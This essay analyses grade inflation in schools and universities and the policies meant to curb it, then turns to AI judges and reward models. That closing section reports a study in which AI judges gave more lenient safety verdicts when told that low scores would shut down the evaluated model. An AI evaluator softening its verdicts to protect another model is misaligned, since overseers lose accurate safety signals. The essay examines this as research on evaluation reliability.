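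### Lenient instructors at the Naval Academy

Students can study less without learning less if they were wasting some of their study time. Insler and colleagues could follow the Naval Academy's randomly assigned students into the next course. In science and mathematics, a committee marks the common final exam, but the instructor still controls much of the course grade.

For each instructor, the researchers estimated how far students exceeded expectations on the exam and how far they exceeded them in the course grade. They then used both estimates to predict grades in the follow-on course. If two instructors' students exceed expectations equally on the exam, higher course grades relative to expectations are a sign of leniency. Students whose instructors were one standard deviation more lenient by this measure earned lower grades in the next course, by 0.08 grade points in science and mathematics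 and 0.14 in history and political science.

The main estimates also control for each student's grade in the first course, which could bias them. A B from a lenient instructor indicates weaker work than a B from a strict one, so among students with equal grades, those from the lenient class should do worse later even if leniency does no harm. But the result was similar without that control. The larger effect in history and political science is less certain because instructors there wrote and graded their own exams.

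Calculus ran for three semesters, so the researchers could see how long the effect lasted. A lenient instructor in the second semester lowered third-semester grades by 0.15 points, and one in the first semester lowered them by 0.08. Compared with two average instructors, two lenient ones lowered a student's grade by about a quarter of a point, and two strict ones raised it by about a third. A student who had one of each got the same grade as a student with two average instructors.

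Insler and colleagues think lenient instructors mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work college takes. Their study design fits this explanation because it compares students whose instructors were equally good at raising exam scores. The harm from leniency must then lie in something the first exam didn't measure, such as study habits.

### A lower cut-off for a whole state

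Lenient instructors may differ from strict ones in ways that no researcher measures. North Carolina provides a different kind of evidence because the state changed the grading scale for its high schools. It lowered the score required for an A from 93 to 90 (Alegria, 2024). The pass mark fell from 70 to 60, according to FutureEd's *Easing Academic Standards Hurts Struggling Students*.

Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency*, used the state's cutoff date for starting school. Children born just before the cutoff start a year earlier than those born just after it, so some students born days apart in 2000 entered ninth grade on opposite sides of the change in grading scale. Late starters are also the oldest in their class, which might affect their grades, so the researchers subtracted the gap between early and late starters in previous years,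 when both groups were graded on the old scale.

In the appendix to the journal version, Bowden and colleagues report that the new scale raised ninth-grade GPA by 0.127 points. Scores in maths courses fell by 1.7 points on the 100-point scale, and students missed 1.26 more days of school. The study found no gain in achievement.

Maths scores might have fallen because teachers no longer had to nudge a 68 up to 70 for a student to pass. The rise in absences is harder to explain that way. Absences rose by about two days among students of middling ability and not at all among the most able. The estimate for the least able was 1.6 days, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. In 2023 the researchers had reported that only high-ability students gained in GPA and only low-ability students missed more school. The later estimates show similar GPA gains in all three groups, so the findings on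 who gained and who lost have not been very stable.

The models of effort suggest why some students would respond this way. A student who will score between 62 and 78, depending on luck and work, has to study to be sure of passing if the pass mark is 70, but is sure to pass without studying if it is 60.

Bowden and colleagues also found a wider gap in ACT scores between stronger and weaker students. That comparison is less clear because the new scale applied to every year group at once, so the comparison students spent part of high school under it. Penn GSE's *Brooks Bowden highlights consequences of lenient grading in "The Economist"* (2024) also reports a small rise in graduation.

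### Lenient teachers, years later

Denning and colleagues (2026) followed students furthest. They estimated each teacher's leniency in Los Angeles and Maryland high schools with an equation of the form

grade = a × this year's test score + b × last year's grade and test scores + other student characteristics + teacher effect + error.

The teacher effect is the part of the grade that the student's record does not explain. If two teachers have students with the same scores and history, the one who gives higher grades has the larger effect. The researchers also measured leniency at the pass mark by replacing the grade with an indicator of whether the student passed. They estimated a teacher's leniency in each year from that teacher's other years, so that they would not mistake an unusually good class for lenient grading.

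They checked the measures in two ways. First, they used leniency estimated from other years to predict the grades a teacher gave in the year left out, with an error of 3 to 11 percent. Second, they tested whether lenient teachers simply had better students, using information the equation had omitted, such as grades from two years earlier, and found a bias of at most 1 percent. When they rebuilt two older measures of leniency and ran the second test on them, they found biases of 25 to 68 percent.

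Gershenson, Holt and Tyner (2024) found in *Making the grade* that students of stricter Algebra I teachers learned more, both that year and in later maths courses. One older measure of strictness, from Gershenson's earlier work, was closely correlated with how much teachers raised test scores, so some of the benefit credited to strict grading may have come from good teaching.

Denning and colleagues therefore compared teachers who were equally good at raising test scores and improving behaviour. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of leniency, with the other kind held constant.

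| Outcome | Average leniency | Leniency at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's test scores, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations in maths, −0.021 in English | No effect |
| Graduation within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 points (weak evidence) |
| Graduation within five years, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| College enrolment a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 points | No effect |
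| Yearly earnings soon after high school, Maryland | −$56 to −$145 | A gain of similar size, clear only in the first three years |

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is small, but it comes from a single year. In maths, it is about a fifth of the effect of a teacher who is one standard deviation better at raising scores. Average leniency lowered later scores for both strong and weak students.

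Lenient grading at the pass mark often had the opposite effect. It reduced the chance of repeating a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and weaker students benefited most. A student who fails a required course has to retake it and may drop out, so a generous D can keep them in school. In the longer term, more of these students enrolled in two-year degrees, but fewer enrolled in or completed four-year ones.

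The researchers estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient on average costs students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings for each year of teaching, or about $2,300 per student. They multiply a loss of about 0.9 percent by lifetime earnings of $522,000 and by 92 students, then halve the result because their measure averages a maths and an English teacher. An earlier draft put the combined loss at about $160,000, which The Hechinger Report mistakenly described as the loss per student. FutureEd's version of the same article makes clear that it was the total.

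The total assumes that a loss observed in the first six years after high school continues for a whole career. It also describes a teacher who is more lenient on average but not at the pass mark. In practice the two kinds of leniency are correlated, at 0.86 in Los Angeles and 0.36 in Maryland. If the gains from pass-mark leniency are real, they would offset about a third of the earnings loss for a typical lenient teacher in Maryland. In Los Angeles, a teacher one standard deviation more lenient on both measures would lower graduation by 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 points from average leniency alone.

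### Evidence that leniency can help

McKenzie and Allensworth (2025), in *Variability in the Grades Teachers’ Give*, reached a more favourable result with records from Chicago's public schools. They compared the grades ninth-grade teachers gave with the same students' grades in the same subject the next autumn. They didn't use test scores to measure leniency, because grades also reflect effort and attendance, which tests miss. They count a teacher as lenient if students get 3.5 and then drop to the usual 3.0, and as effective if students do unusually well the next year.

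Compared with an equally effective colleague, a teacher who graded one standard deviation more leniently raised students' final high school GPA by 0.064 points and their chance of graduating by 0.4 percentage points. The inflated grade itself was about 0.29 points higher, which accounts for only 0.018 points of the GPA gain when averaged over sixteen core courses. Students also did better in their other classes, perhaps because a good grade made them more confident.

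This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems. If lenient grading causes students to learn less, they should get lower grades the next year, and McKenzie and Allensworth would then count their teacher as less effective. Because they compare equally effective teachers, their comparison leaves out the main way leniency could do harm. Their result is good evidence that a higher grade helps a student who has learned the same amount, but it doesn't show whether students of lenient teachers do learn the same amount. In Chicago, lenient teachers tended to be less effective (correlation −0.48).

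The study does not separate leniency at the pass mark from leniency higher up, so the benefits may also come mostly from students who would otherwise have failed. When the researchers compared teachers within the same school, leniency was associated with slightly lower tenth-grade grades and ACT scores. They caution that this check probably removes too much, because the median school had only two ninth-grade teachers in a subject.

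### If everyone's grades rise together

Most of this evidence compares lenient and strict graders working at the same time. An employer doesn't know which ninth-grade teachers were generous, so it cannot correct for their leniency. People who consider grade inflation harmless could reply that a general rise is different because everyone knows about it. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how grading changed over time.

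Their earnings results still count against part of the defence. If employers had taken inflated grades at face value, students of lenient teachers should have earned more, at least at first, but they earned less. Either employers paid little attention to high school grades, or the students lost more in skills and schooling than they gained from higher grades. Better-informed employers would not have made up the loss in either case.

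Students missed more school under North Carolina's new grading scale, even though it comes closest to the kind of inflation that should be harmless. The change was public, it applied to the whole state at once, and any college could have adjusted for it. A sudden change may affect behaviour differently from a slow one, however, and the clearest results cover only the first year.

Harvard's students, on the other hand, report studying more hours per course than students did ten years ago, even though A's are now far more common. Strong students competing for places at medical and law schools may respond to general inflation by working just as hard but spreading the effort over more courses and credentials. That would harm them in a different way from the lost learning in Los Angeles, and employers could not remove the harm by reading transcripts more carefully.

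## Attempts to bring grades back down

Several universities have tried to lower grades or make them more informative. Some published how each course was graded and hoped that students and instructors would respond. Others limited the number of high grades. Either approach can make students easier to tell apart without restoring the earlier grading standard.

### Publishing how courses are graded

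In April 1996 Cornell University's faculty senate voted to publish every course's median grade online and print it on transcripts. *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005) quotes the rationale that a B-minus in a course with a median of C-plus can be a better performance than a B-plus in a course with a median of A. If employers could see the medians, students would have less to fear from strict courses and might take more of them.

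Cornell began publishing median course grades online in the 1997–98 academic year. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) reports that the university had still not added them to transcripts more than a decade after the vote to do so. Students could use the medians to find easy courses, but employers could not use them to discount grades.

Bar and Zussman model what students do with this information. Two courses are equally popular as long as nobody knows how they are graded. Grades run from 0 to 1, and a student's grade in a course with median M is

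grade = 2(1 − M)r + 2M − 1,

where r is the student's rank in the class, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The top student gets a 1 in either course and has no reason to prefer the lenient one. Weaker students gain more from leniency. In one example the medians are 0.875 and 0.625. Once students know this, the lenient course attracts three-quarters of the weakest students but only half of the strongest. Over the whole range of ability, about 65 percent of students choose it, and the average grade rises from 0.75 to 0.79 although neither instructor has changed anything.

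Cornell's records fit this model. Bar and Zussman used more than 800,000 grades from the College of Arts and Sciences between 1990 and 2004. Visits to the website peaked just before and during course registration. Before Cornell published course medians, enrolment in a course did not depend on its past median. Afterwards, courses with higher medians attracted more students, though the most able students were less drawn to them. Morrill cites the 2009 study's estimate that this shift in enrolment produced about 45 percent of the later rise in grades. Instructors do not seem to have responded to the medians.

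Printing each course's median grade on transcripts, as Dartmouth College does, might have given students a reason to choose strict courses. But Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2012) show in *Putting Grades in Context* that such policies can change who enrols in which course in ways that make some transcripts less informative than before.

Occidental College instead sent instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues'. According to Morrill's summary of a 2016 study, grades rose in low-grading courses relative to the others, while grades in high-grading courses stayed where they were. The gap between courses narrowed, but the average did not fall. Strict instructors who learn that their colleagues are generous have a good reason to stop penalising their own students, while generous instructors have little to gain from becoming stricter.

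Knowing about differences in grading does not remove them. North Carolina State University publishes the grades of every section, yet in spring 2026 the share of A's in its microeconomics course ranged from 21 to 79 percent. The economics blog econlife (2026) reports that 52 percent of economics grades at Yale were A's or A-minuses, compared with 92 percent in the history of science.

Morrill argues that telling students about grading should make these differences larger. In the model of the instructor described earlier, the pull towards leniency is b = α − δγ, where α is the gain from better evaluations, δ is how strongly enrolment responds to grades and γ is the cost of an extra student. If α and γ are unrelated, the variance of b across instructors is

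Var(b) = Var(α) + δ²Var(γ).

Publishing grades raises δ, which gives instructors who want more students a stronger reason to be generous and those who want fewer a stronger reason to be strict. Suppose α and γ each have a standard deviation of 0.05, and every instructor has a net restraint of 0.6. If δ doubles from 1 to 2, the standard deviation of the share of A's across sections rises from about 12 percentage points to about 19. At Cornell, students responded to the medians but instructors did not, so the evidence there supports only half of this argument.

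### Wellesley's cap on course averages

Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, told its instructors that from autumn 2004 the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B-plus. An instructor with an unusually good class could write to the administration to explain a higher average. The college reported each department's grades at faculty meetings, so colleagues could see who was breaking the rule.

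Most science departments and economics were already below the cap. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, therefore compared them with the departments that had to lower their grades. The estimated effect of the policy is

(change in high-grading departments) − (change in low-grading departments).

Average grades fell by about 0.22 points in the high-grading departments and 0.05 in the others, for an estimated effect of about −0.17 points. The gap between the two groups roughly halved. The estimate barely changed when the researchers compared the same student's grades in both kinds of department, so weaker students moving into the high-grading departments do not explain the drop.

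The departments complied mostly by giving B's to students who would previously have got A's, which reduced compression at the top, as intended. Straight A's had made up 29 percent of their grades, and the policy cut that share by 14 percentage points. Grades of C-minus or below did not become more common. The share of students graduating *magna cum laude* (the second-highest honours) from these departments fell from 20 to 16 percent.

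Grades in the affected departments fell more for some students than others, dropping by 0.36 points for Black students and 0.30 for students with the lowest verbal SAT scores. Butcher and colleagues think bunched grades may have hidden differences in learning, in which case the college can now see who needs help. They also acknowledge that greater pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse; grades alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

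Enrolment in the affected courses fell by almost a fifth relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in these subjects fell by about 30 percent. These relative figures probably overstate the departments' own losses, because a student who moves from one group to the other lowers the first and raises the second. Enrolment in advanced courses, which were exempt from the cap, did not change, so the affected subjects had not simply become less popular. Students who changed majors mostly moved to economics, which gives little support to the hope that stricter grading in the humanities will produce more scientists.

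Ratings of instructors in the affected departments also dropped by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share of students who would "strongly recommend" their instructor fell 5 points from 61 percent. This is better evidence that grades affect evaluations than the correlations at Texas Tech, because the college lowered grades for reasons unrelated to how well any one instructor taught. It also suggests that Harvard's faculty have some reason to fear grading more strictly than their colleagues do. But some students may have been reacting to the policy as well as to their own grades.

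The cap lowered grades because everyone knew the number and the college checked compliance in public. It held fairly well, although averages in the affected departments rose slightly above 3.33 from spring 2006. Some faculty objected that the cap violated academic freedom and ignored differences between disciplines, according to Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*. Students and recent graduates worried about competing with people from colleges that had kept their generous grades, a problem Butcher and colleagues call "unilateral disarmament".

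### Princeton's target

In the same year as Wellesley's cap, Princeton adopted a target of no more than 35 percent A's in each department. Because the target applied to departments rather than courses, a department could offset generous grading in a seminar with strict grading in a lecture.

Princeton abandoned the policy in 2014. Its president agreed with a faculty committee that students needed clear signals about their work, but thought the numerical targets were "undermining our goals rather than advancing them", as Inside Higher Ed reported. Faculty who stop believing in a limit can therefore remove it in one vote, even if it took years to establish. Princeton has not tried again. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) found in September that most of its peers were taking some action against grade inflation and Princeton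 was not.

### Harvard's request and its cap

Harvard's first step came in October 2025, when Claybaugh published her report and urged faculty to restrain their grading. That autumn, A's made up 53.4 percent of grades, down from 60.2 percent the year before. Wellesley's high-grading departments had also lowered their grades a little while the college was still debating its cap, so attention to grades may be enough to lower them slightly.

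It is less clear that such a fall would last or spread. The Harvard figures compare one semester with a full year. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in philosophy rose from 62 to 66 percent in 2025–26. It had been 30 percent ten years earlier. Rinard, who teaches in the college, doubted that the cap was the best solution but thought the trend would eventually make grades meaningless.

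The faculty voted in May 2026, by 458 to 201, to limit A's from autumn 2027. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* sets out the rule. In a course with n students, an instructor may give at most

0.2n + 4

A's, and as many A-minuses as they like. The share of the class that can get an A is therefore 0.2 + 4/n.

| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
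|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

The college expects A's to fall to about a third of letter grades. If every course used its full allowance, the overall share would be 0.2 plus 4 divided by the average class size, which comes to a third when the average class has 30 students. The committee's chair said that about 60 percent of courses already complied, according to a report republished by WFMD, a radio station. That many courses can comply even when the median grade is an A because small seminars may give A's to a large share of their students.

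The four extra A's protect small classes, where a few excellent students can easily make up half the group. They also give students a reason to prefer small classes and departments a reason to create them. Instructors can award 24 A's in a lecture course of 100 students, but a total of 40 across five courses of 20.

Partly to reduce this problem, the Harvard faculty also voted 498 to 157 to decide honours and prizes by a student's average percentile rank instead of their GPA. A student ranked near the top of a large lecture will get credit for it even if the instructor had no A left to give. The College Fix reports that the committee originally presented the two measures as a pair, because ranks would stop students from avoiding large or difficult courses. But the ranks will not appear on transcripts, so employers and graduate schools will still see only letter grades.

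Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against an amendment to add a "satisfactory-plus" grade. Without it, the option is less attractive to instructors who want to recognise outstanding work, and students may find these courses easier to neglect. When Wellesley made first-semester courses pass/fail, the letter grades that students would otherwise have received fell by 0.13 points. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2022) concluded in *Making the (Letter) Grade* that students were probably making less effort.

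Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that 85 percent of students who responded to a survey by the undergraduate association opposed the cap. Richard Thomas, a classicist, warned that it would bring "cut-throat competition" to small classes that ought to be collaborative. Stephanie Burt, a professor of English, agreed that it could discourage group work but thought this was worth accepting to solve a problem that no instructor could solve alone. The magazine's *Faculty Set to Vote on Grade Inflation Proposal* reports that, according to one of the committee's leaders, junior faculty had privately been relieved at the prospect of "cover" for the grades they wanted to give. If so, they had kept their own standards, and incentives explain at least some of the leniency at Harvard.

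The cap is already changing how people teach. Claybaugh has encouraged faculty to follow it a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that some music and drama instructors are replacing general impressions with more concrete measures of performance, and that others may drop letter grades. Rinard plans a three-hour final and two written exams for a course on happiness, and wants everyone who does excellent work to get at least an A-minus.

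The cap on A's still leaves room for a high class average. If an instructor gave 24 students in a class of 100 an A and everyone else an A-minus, the average would be 3.75. The grades would separate the top quarter of the class from the rest, but would not distinguish among the remaining students. Wellesley's cap on averages was stricter in this respect, because an instructor who gave mostly A's and A-minuses could not keep the average under 3.33.

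Yale was also debating a cap on A's in November 2026, which critics feared would set students against one another, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). A Yale report on public trust in universities had suggested a much harsher measure, an average GPA of 3.0. An earlier Yale committee had sought to relieve grade compression by replacing letters with a 100-point scale but dropped the idea, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Committee rethinks solution to grade "compression"*. The scale would have let instructors distinguish more finely between good students, but it would not have stopped marks from drifting towards 100.

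### Separating the student from the course

A percentile rank depends on who else is in the class. An average student in Mathematics 55, a difficult Harvard course for first-years, might rank near the top of almost any other mathematics course. The Harvard Crimson's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects to the cap for the same reason, arguing that courses can share a grading standard without having the same distribution of grades.

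The economists Joshua Gans and Scott Kominers propose to correct for this with the information already in students' transcripts. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability*, write a student's performance in a course as

performance = student's ability − course's difficulty + chance.

Separating the first two terms takes a set of overlapping transcripts rather than a single grade. Suppose Ana gets a B-plus (3.3) in chemistry and Ben gets an A-minus (3.7) in film studies. They share no courses, but Carla took both and got a B (3.0) in chemistry and an A (4.0) in film studies. Leaving chance aside, Ana did 0.3 points better than Carla, and Ben did 0.3 points worse. Ana therefore comes out 0.6 points ahead of Ben, although her grade was 0.4 points lower. With thousands of students, the same reasoning can extend to people linked only through a long chain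 of classmates.

The method needs some students, like Carla, to take courses outside their own field. It also assumes that Carla is about as good at film studies as at chemistry. Where students have different strengths, the transcripts do not produce a single ranking unless the university decides what it wants to compare. If all three students had got A's, there would have been no differences in grades for the method to use, so compression damages the data that the correction needs.

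If employers and prize committees used adjusted grades, students would gain nothing from choosing an easy course. Gans and Kominers point out in *What Does A Grade Mean?* that instructors could then no longer attract students by grading generously. This would remove one pressure towards inflation, though the pressure from evaluations would remain.

The adjustment cannot show whether grading as a whole has become too lenient. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, explains that the model's course term combines the difficulty of the material, the strictness of the instructor and the quality of the class. The method also recovers students' abilities only relative to the average. If every instructor adds half a point to every grade, the adjustment still puts Ana 0.6 points ahead of Ben.

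Following the same students over several years helps a little. If everyone's grades go up by 0.1 between their second and third years, something has changed. But students also get better at their subjects during college, and transcripts alone can't distinguish a steady improvement of 0.1 points a year from a standard that slips by the same amount.

Gans and Kominers also criticise caps on A's, because a cap makes the meaning of an A depend more on who enrols. They prefer a rule that responds to a course's average grade, much as a central bank raises interest rates when inflation exceeds its target. In their model, this rule can hold average grades at a target while leaving instructors free to spread grades out within a course. However, the university has to choose the target and cannot determine the right one from transcripts.

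### Penalising distance from the department average

Morrill suggests a rule that needs no target. The head of a department compares each instructor's share of A's with the department's average and penalises those whose share is far from it in either direction. The penalty could be anything from an awkward conversation to the loss of a contract.

If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, an instructor chooses

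g = (λĝ + ρḡ)/(λ + ρ),

where ĝ is the share of A's they would give if left alone, ḡ is the department's average, λ is their net restraint and ρ is the severity of the penalty. Suppose half the instructors in a large department prefer to give 80 percent A's and half prefer 40, with λ = 0.6 and ρ = 1.2. The lenient half moves down to about 67 percent and the strict half up to about 53. The gap between them shrinks by two-thirds, and the average stays at 60 percent.

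Students benefit because their grades depend less on which section they joined. But the penalty has no effect on a shift that all instructors share. If both halves become ten points more lenient, the average rises to 70 percent, everyone is as far from it as before, and nobody's penalty increases. The index Harvard used to send its professors had the same weakness.

Some penalties could even make a shift in grades easier. Suppose the penalty for departing from the average grade rises by the same amount for each point of distance, starting with the first. If that amount is large enough, each instructor will match the others' grades, and a department in which every student gets an A can be stable. Morrill proposes tolerating small departures from the average, so that the standard instructors personally think is right still has some influence on their grades.

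This solution relies on instructors having such a standard. Morrill notes that if their net restraint were zero, grades would be as stable after any common shift as they were before it. Similarly, if instructors measured their grades only against last year's, the penalty would keep their grades close together while those grades rose.

### Ranking, level and enforcement

Several of these remedies make it easier to rank students. Fewer affect the level of grades, and none shows whether the standard behind the grades has changed.

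| Remedy | Ranking of students | Level of grades | If every grader becomes more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians published to students | Little help to employers who cannot see them | Rose at Cornell | Medians rise, but the cause is unclear |
| Private reports to instructors | Courses become more comparable | Did not fall at Occidental | The comparison with colleagues does not change |
| Cap on course averages | Less bunching at the top | Fell at Wellesley | Averages cannot rise far above the cap |
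| Cap on A's | The best students stand out | A's should fall at Harvard | A's stop at the cap, but A-minuses can increase |
| Percentile ranks | Clear within a course, weaker between courses | No direct effect | Ranks do not change |
| Adjusted transcripts | Comparable across courses | No direct effect | Rankings do not change |
| Penalty for distance from the average | Sections become more comparable | No effect | Penalties do not change |

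A registrar can calculate percentile ranks or adjusted grades without asking instructors to grade differently. These methods correct only how people read the grades, so an instructor who wants to please students can keep giving A's. Lowering the grades themselves takes collective enforcement, because an instructor who acts alone risks losing students and good evaluations. Even at Wellesley, where the whole college adopted the rule, the departments that had to change lost students and got worse evaluations. Harvard's cap should spread these losses more evenly because it will apply to most courses at once, but it cannot limit grades at Princeton or Yale.

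A cap on A's can also hold the share of A's steady while the standard moves. In the formula from the beginning, g = 1 − F(τ), the university fixes the share g, and the cut-off τ depends on the quality of the class's work. Suppose essay quality has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. If 24 percent of the class gets an A, the cut-off is about 82. If students learn less over the following decade and the mean falls to 70, the cut-off falls to about 77 and the transcripts look the same. The cut-off can also rise if AI systems improve everyone's homework, and students will then need better-looking essays for an A even if they know no more than before.

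Morrill points out that a common exam or a shared marking scheme would hold different sections of a course to the same standard. The department would still have to decide what that standard is. To keep to it, the department would need a fixed reference, such as repeated exam questions or old essays marked again, and would have to be willing to adjust the cut-offs if they had moved.

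## What the precedent predicts for AI evaluators

Universities and AI developers can both keep old work and grade it again, but AI developers can also keep the evaluator that graded it. They will need to use this ability because most causes of grade inflation have counterparts in AI evaluation.

This applies to both AI judges and reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models involve the same design choices and end up with the same weaknesses.

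### Where the push could come from

The developer who chooses an AI judge and writes its instructions usually hopes for good scores, even though the judge itself has no tenure decision to face or seats in a course to fill.

Developers can make a judge more lenient without making it less accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on the same 600 answers to difficult questions. The judges also received the correct answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. Design choices rarely changed that figure, but they changed the direction of the errors. Switching models moved the share of errors that passed a wrong answer by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9. Since 3.5 percent of verdicts were wrong, even the larger shift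 would change the pass rate by only about 4 points.

Evaluators have more room for leniency where the right verdict is a matter of judgement. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), loosening the wording of a safety rubric flipped between 32 and 70.5 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost all of these changes were from unsafe to safe. A team that rewrites a rubric this way knows it has changed the standard, but it may not notice the same change when it tries several prompts and keeps the one it likes best.

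Suppose a team writes three equally accurate prompts whose average scores differ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and keeps the one that gives its own model the highest score. On average, that prompt will be about 0.17 points more lenient than a typical one. If the next three candidates are edits of the winner, scores rise by about another 0.17 points, and the same happens with every revision. If the team instead writes each set of prompts from scratch and fits them to the same human labels, scores stay about 0.17 points too high. As with professors, small increases in leniency accumulate only when each round starts from the previous one.

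Nobody on this team means to inflate scores. Developers may also look harder for faults in the judge after a disappointing score than after a good one. Correcting only the errors that lowered scores would push scores up in the same way. These are guesses about how teams behave, and some teams have the opposite motive. A company that sells a difficult benchmark wants it to stay difficult and may prefer the strictest judge.

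Telling an AI judge what its scores will lead to can change its verdicts. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence to the instructions of three judges, stating, for example, that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the verdicts became more lenient or did not change. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. So a judge with no career at stake can still be lenient for the evaluated model's sake, or at least give the verdicts one would expect if it were. But a sentence that stays in the prompt would raise scores only once, rather than year after year.

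### The developer as an interested evaluator

*Strategic Evaluation* provides a way to separate a judge's errors from a developer's interests. It describes an evaluation using four sets of outcomes:

| Set | Outcomes in the set |
|---|---|
| R | Those the subject can reach |
| P | Those that pass the test |
| Iₑ | Those the evaluator wants to approve |
| Iₛ | Those society would want the evaluator to approve |

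In these terms, grade inflation means that Iₑ grows relative to Iₛ. Universities become willing to approve work that the public would rather they rejected, and students have no reason to object.

In AI evaluation, the subject is the model, the evaluator is the developer and the judge is the developer's test. Suppose a long, empty answer gets a high score. That outcome is in P but not in Iₑ, because rewarding padding doesn't help the developer build a useful model. This is an ordinary error that the developer has good reason to fix. Suppose instead that a model narrowly passes a lenient safety test and the developer is eager to release it. That outcome is in P and Iₑ but not in Iₛ, and better engineering won't help, because the test already does what the developer wants.

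This framework therefore predicts that developers will guard their training rewards more carefully than their release tests. A misleading reward produces a worse model, which costs the developer money, while the harm from a lenient release test falls mostly on other people, at least at first. But like the economic models of instructors and schools, the framework explains why leniency might be too high but not why it would keep growing.

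*Strategic Evaluation* points out that each evaluator may need its own independent oversight. A second AI judge can catch the first one's errors, but if the same developer chooses both, adding the second doesn't bring in anyone with a different interest.

### Judges that learn from judges

Professors learn last year's standard from old grades and colleagues, while AI judges can learn it more directly, when developers train a new judge on an old one's verdicts. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) notes that judges annotate training data for new models, which may inherit the judges' biases.

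Copying alone does not raise scores, because a judge that perfectly reproduces its predecessor's scores inherits its leniency without adding to it. In the accumulation formula, this is the case where w is 1 and b is 0. Scores rise only if something favours generous verdicts when developers select the training data.

Scores could drift upward under Meta-Rewarding, the self-judging method in the survey by Silva and colleagues, because the model chooses which of its own judgements to train on. Suppose two judgements of the same answer differ by one point and the model picks the higher one 55 percent of the time. The chosen judgements then average 0.05 points higher than the full set. If each new judge learns that shift completely, scores rise by a full point in twenty rounds. If the model picks the higher one exactly half the time, scores may move up or down but have no tendency to rise. The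 method's designers found that it favoured longer judgements and corrected for this. Their finding shows that an unintended preference can enter the selection, but not that the model prefers lenient judgements.

Anchoring can also occur within a single evaluation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges whose prompts include information from an earlier evaluation, which can happen when a model revises its work and resubmits it. This resembles the anchoring among essay raters but is easier to fix, because the developer can delete the earlier scores from the prompt.

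### Judges that shift together

AI judges can share a norm because they come from the same or similar models, whereas professors come to share one by working in the same place.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one judge for several verdicts on the same item. On one test set, errors within a jury correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. With the weakest judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

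These correlations describe errors at one moment, not drift, but they suggest that adding similar judges to a panel mostly repeats the same judgment. If new training data made that judgment more lenient, the whole panel's scores would probably rise.

*BA-DPO* (2026) proves a related limit for preference votes. It writes the bias of annotator k as

θₖ = θ̄ + εₖ,

where θ̄ is the average bias of all annotators and εₖ is how far this one departs from it. Given enough overlap between annotators, their votes determine every εₖ but never θ̄. If all annotators favour some feature of an answer, the votes look exactly as they would if that feature really made answers better. A department in which everyone has become equally generous has the same problem.

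Grades may also rise as graders gain experience, but this cause has no clear counterpart in AI judges, because scoring answers does not change their weights.

### When a uniform rise changes nothing

The analogy with grade inflation fails during training, where a judge can often add half a point to every answer's score without changing the result. The same increase in every professor's grades would change students' transcripts.

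Many reward models learn from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked people to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt and then trained a reward model on every pair. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into the predicted chance that people prefer y_w. Scores of 2 and 1 give a chance of 73 percent, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding a constant c to both scores has no effect, because

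(r(x, y_w) + c) − (r(x, y_l) + c) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the scale. The InstructGPT researchers set it by shifting the rewards so that answers written by their human labellers averaged 0. Without a reference point like this, saying that one reward model gives higher scores than another would be meaningless.

The next stage of training, in which the scores shape a language model, can also remove a uniform rise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several answers to each question and compares their scores only with one another. *Part I* (2025), a study of such methods, gives the formula for the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training favours it:

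Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

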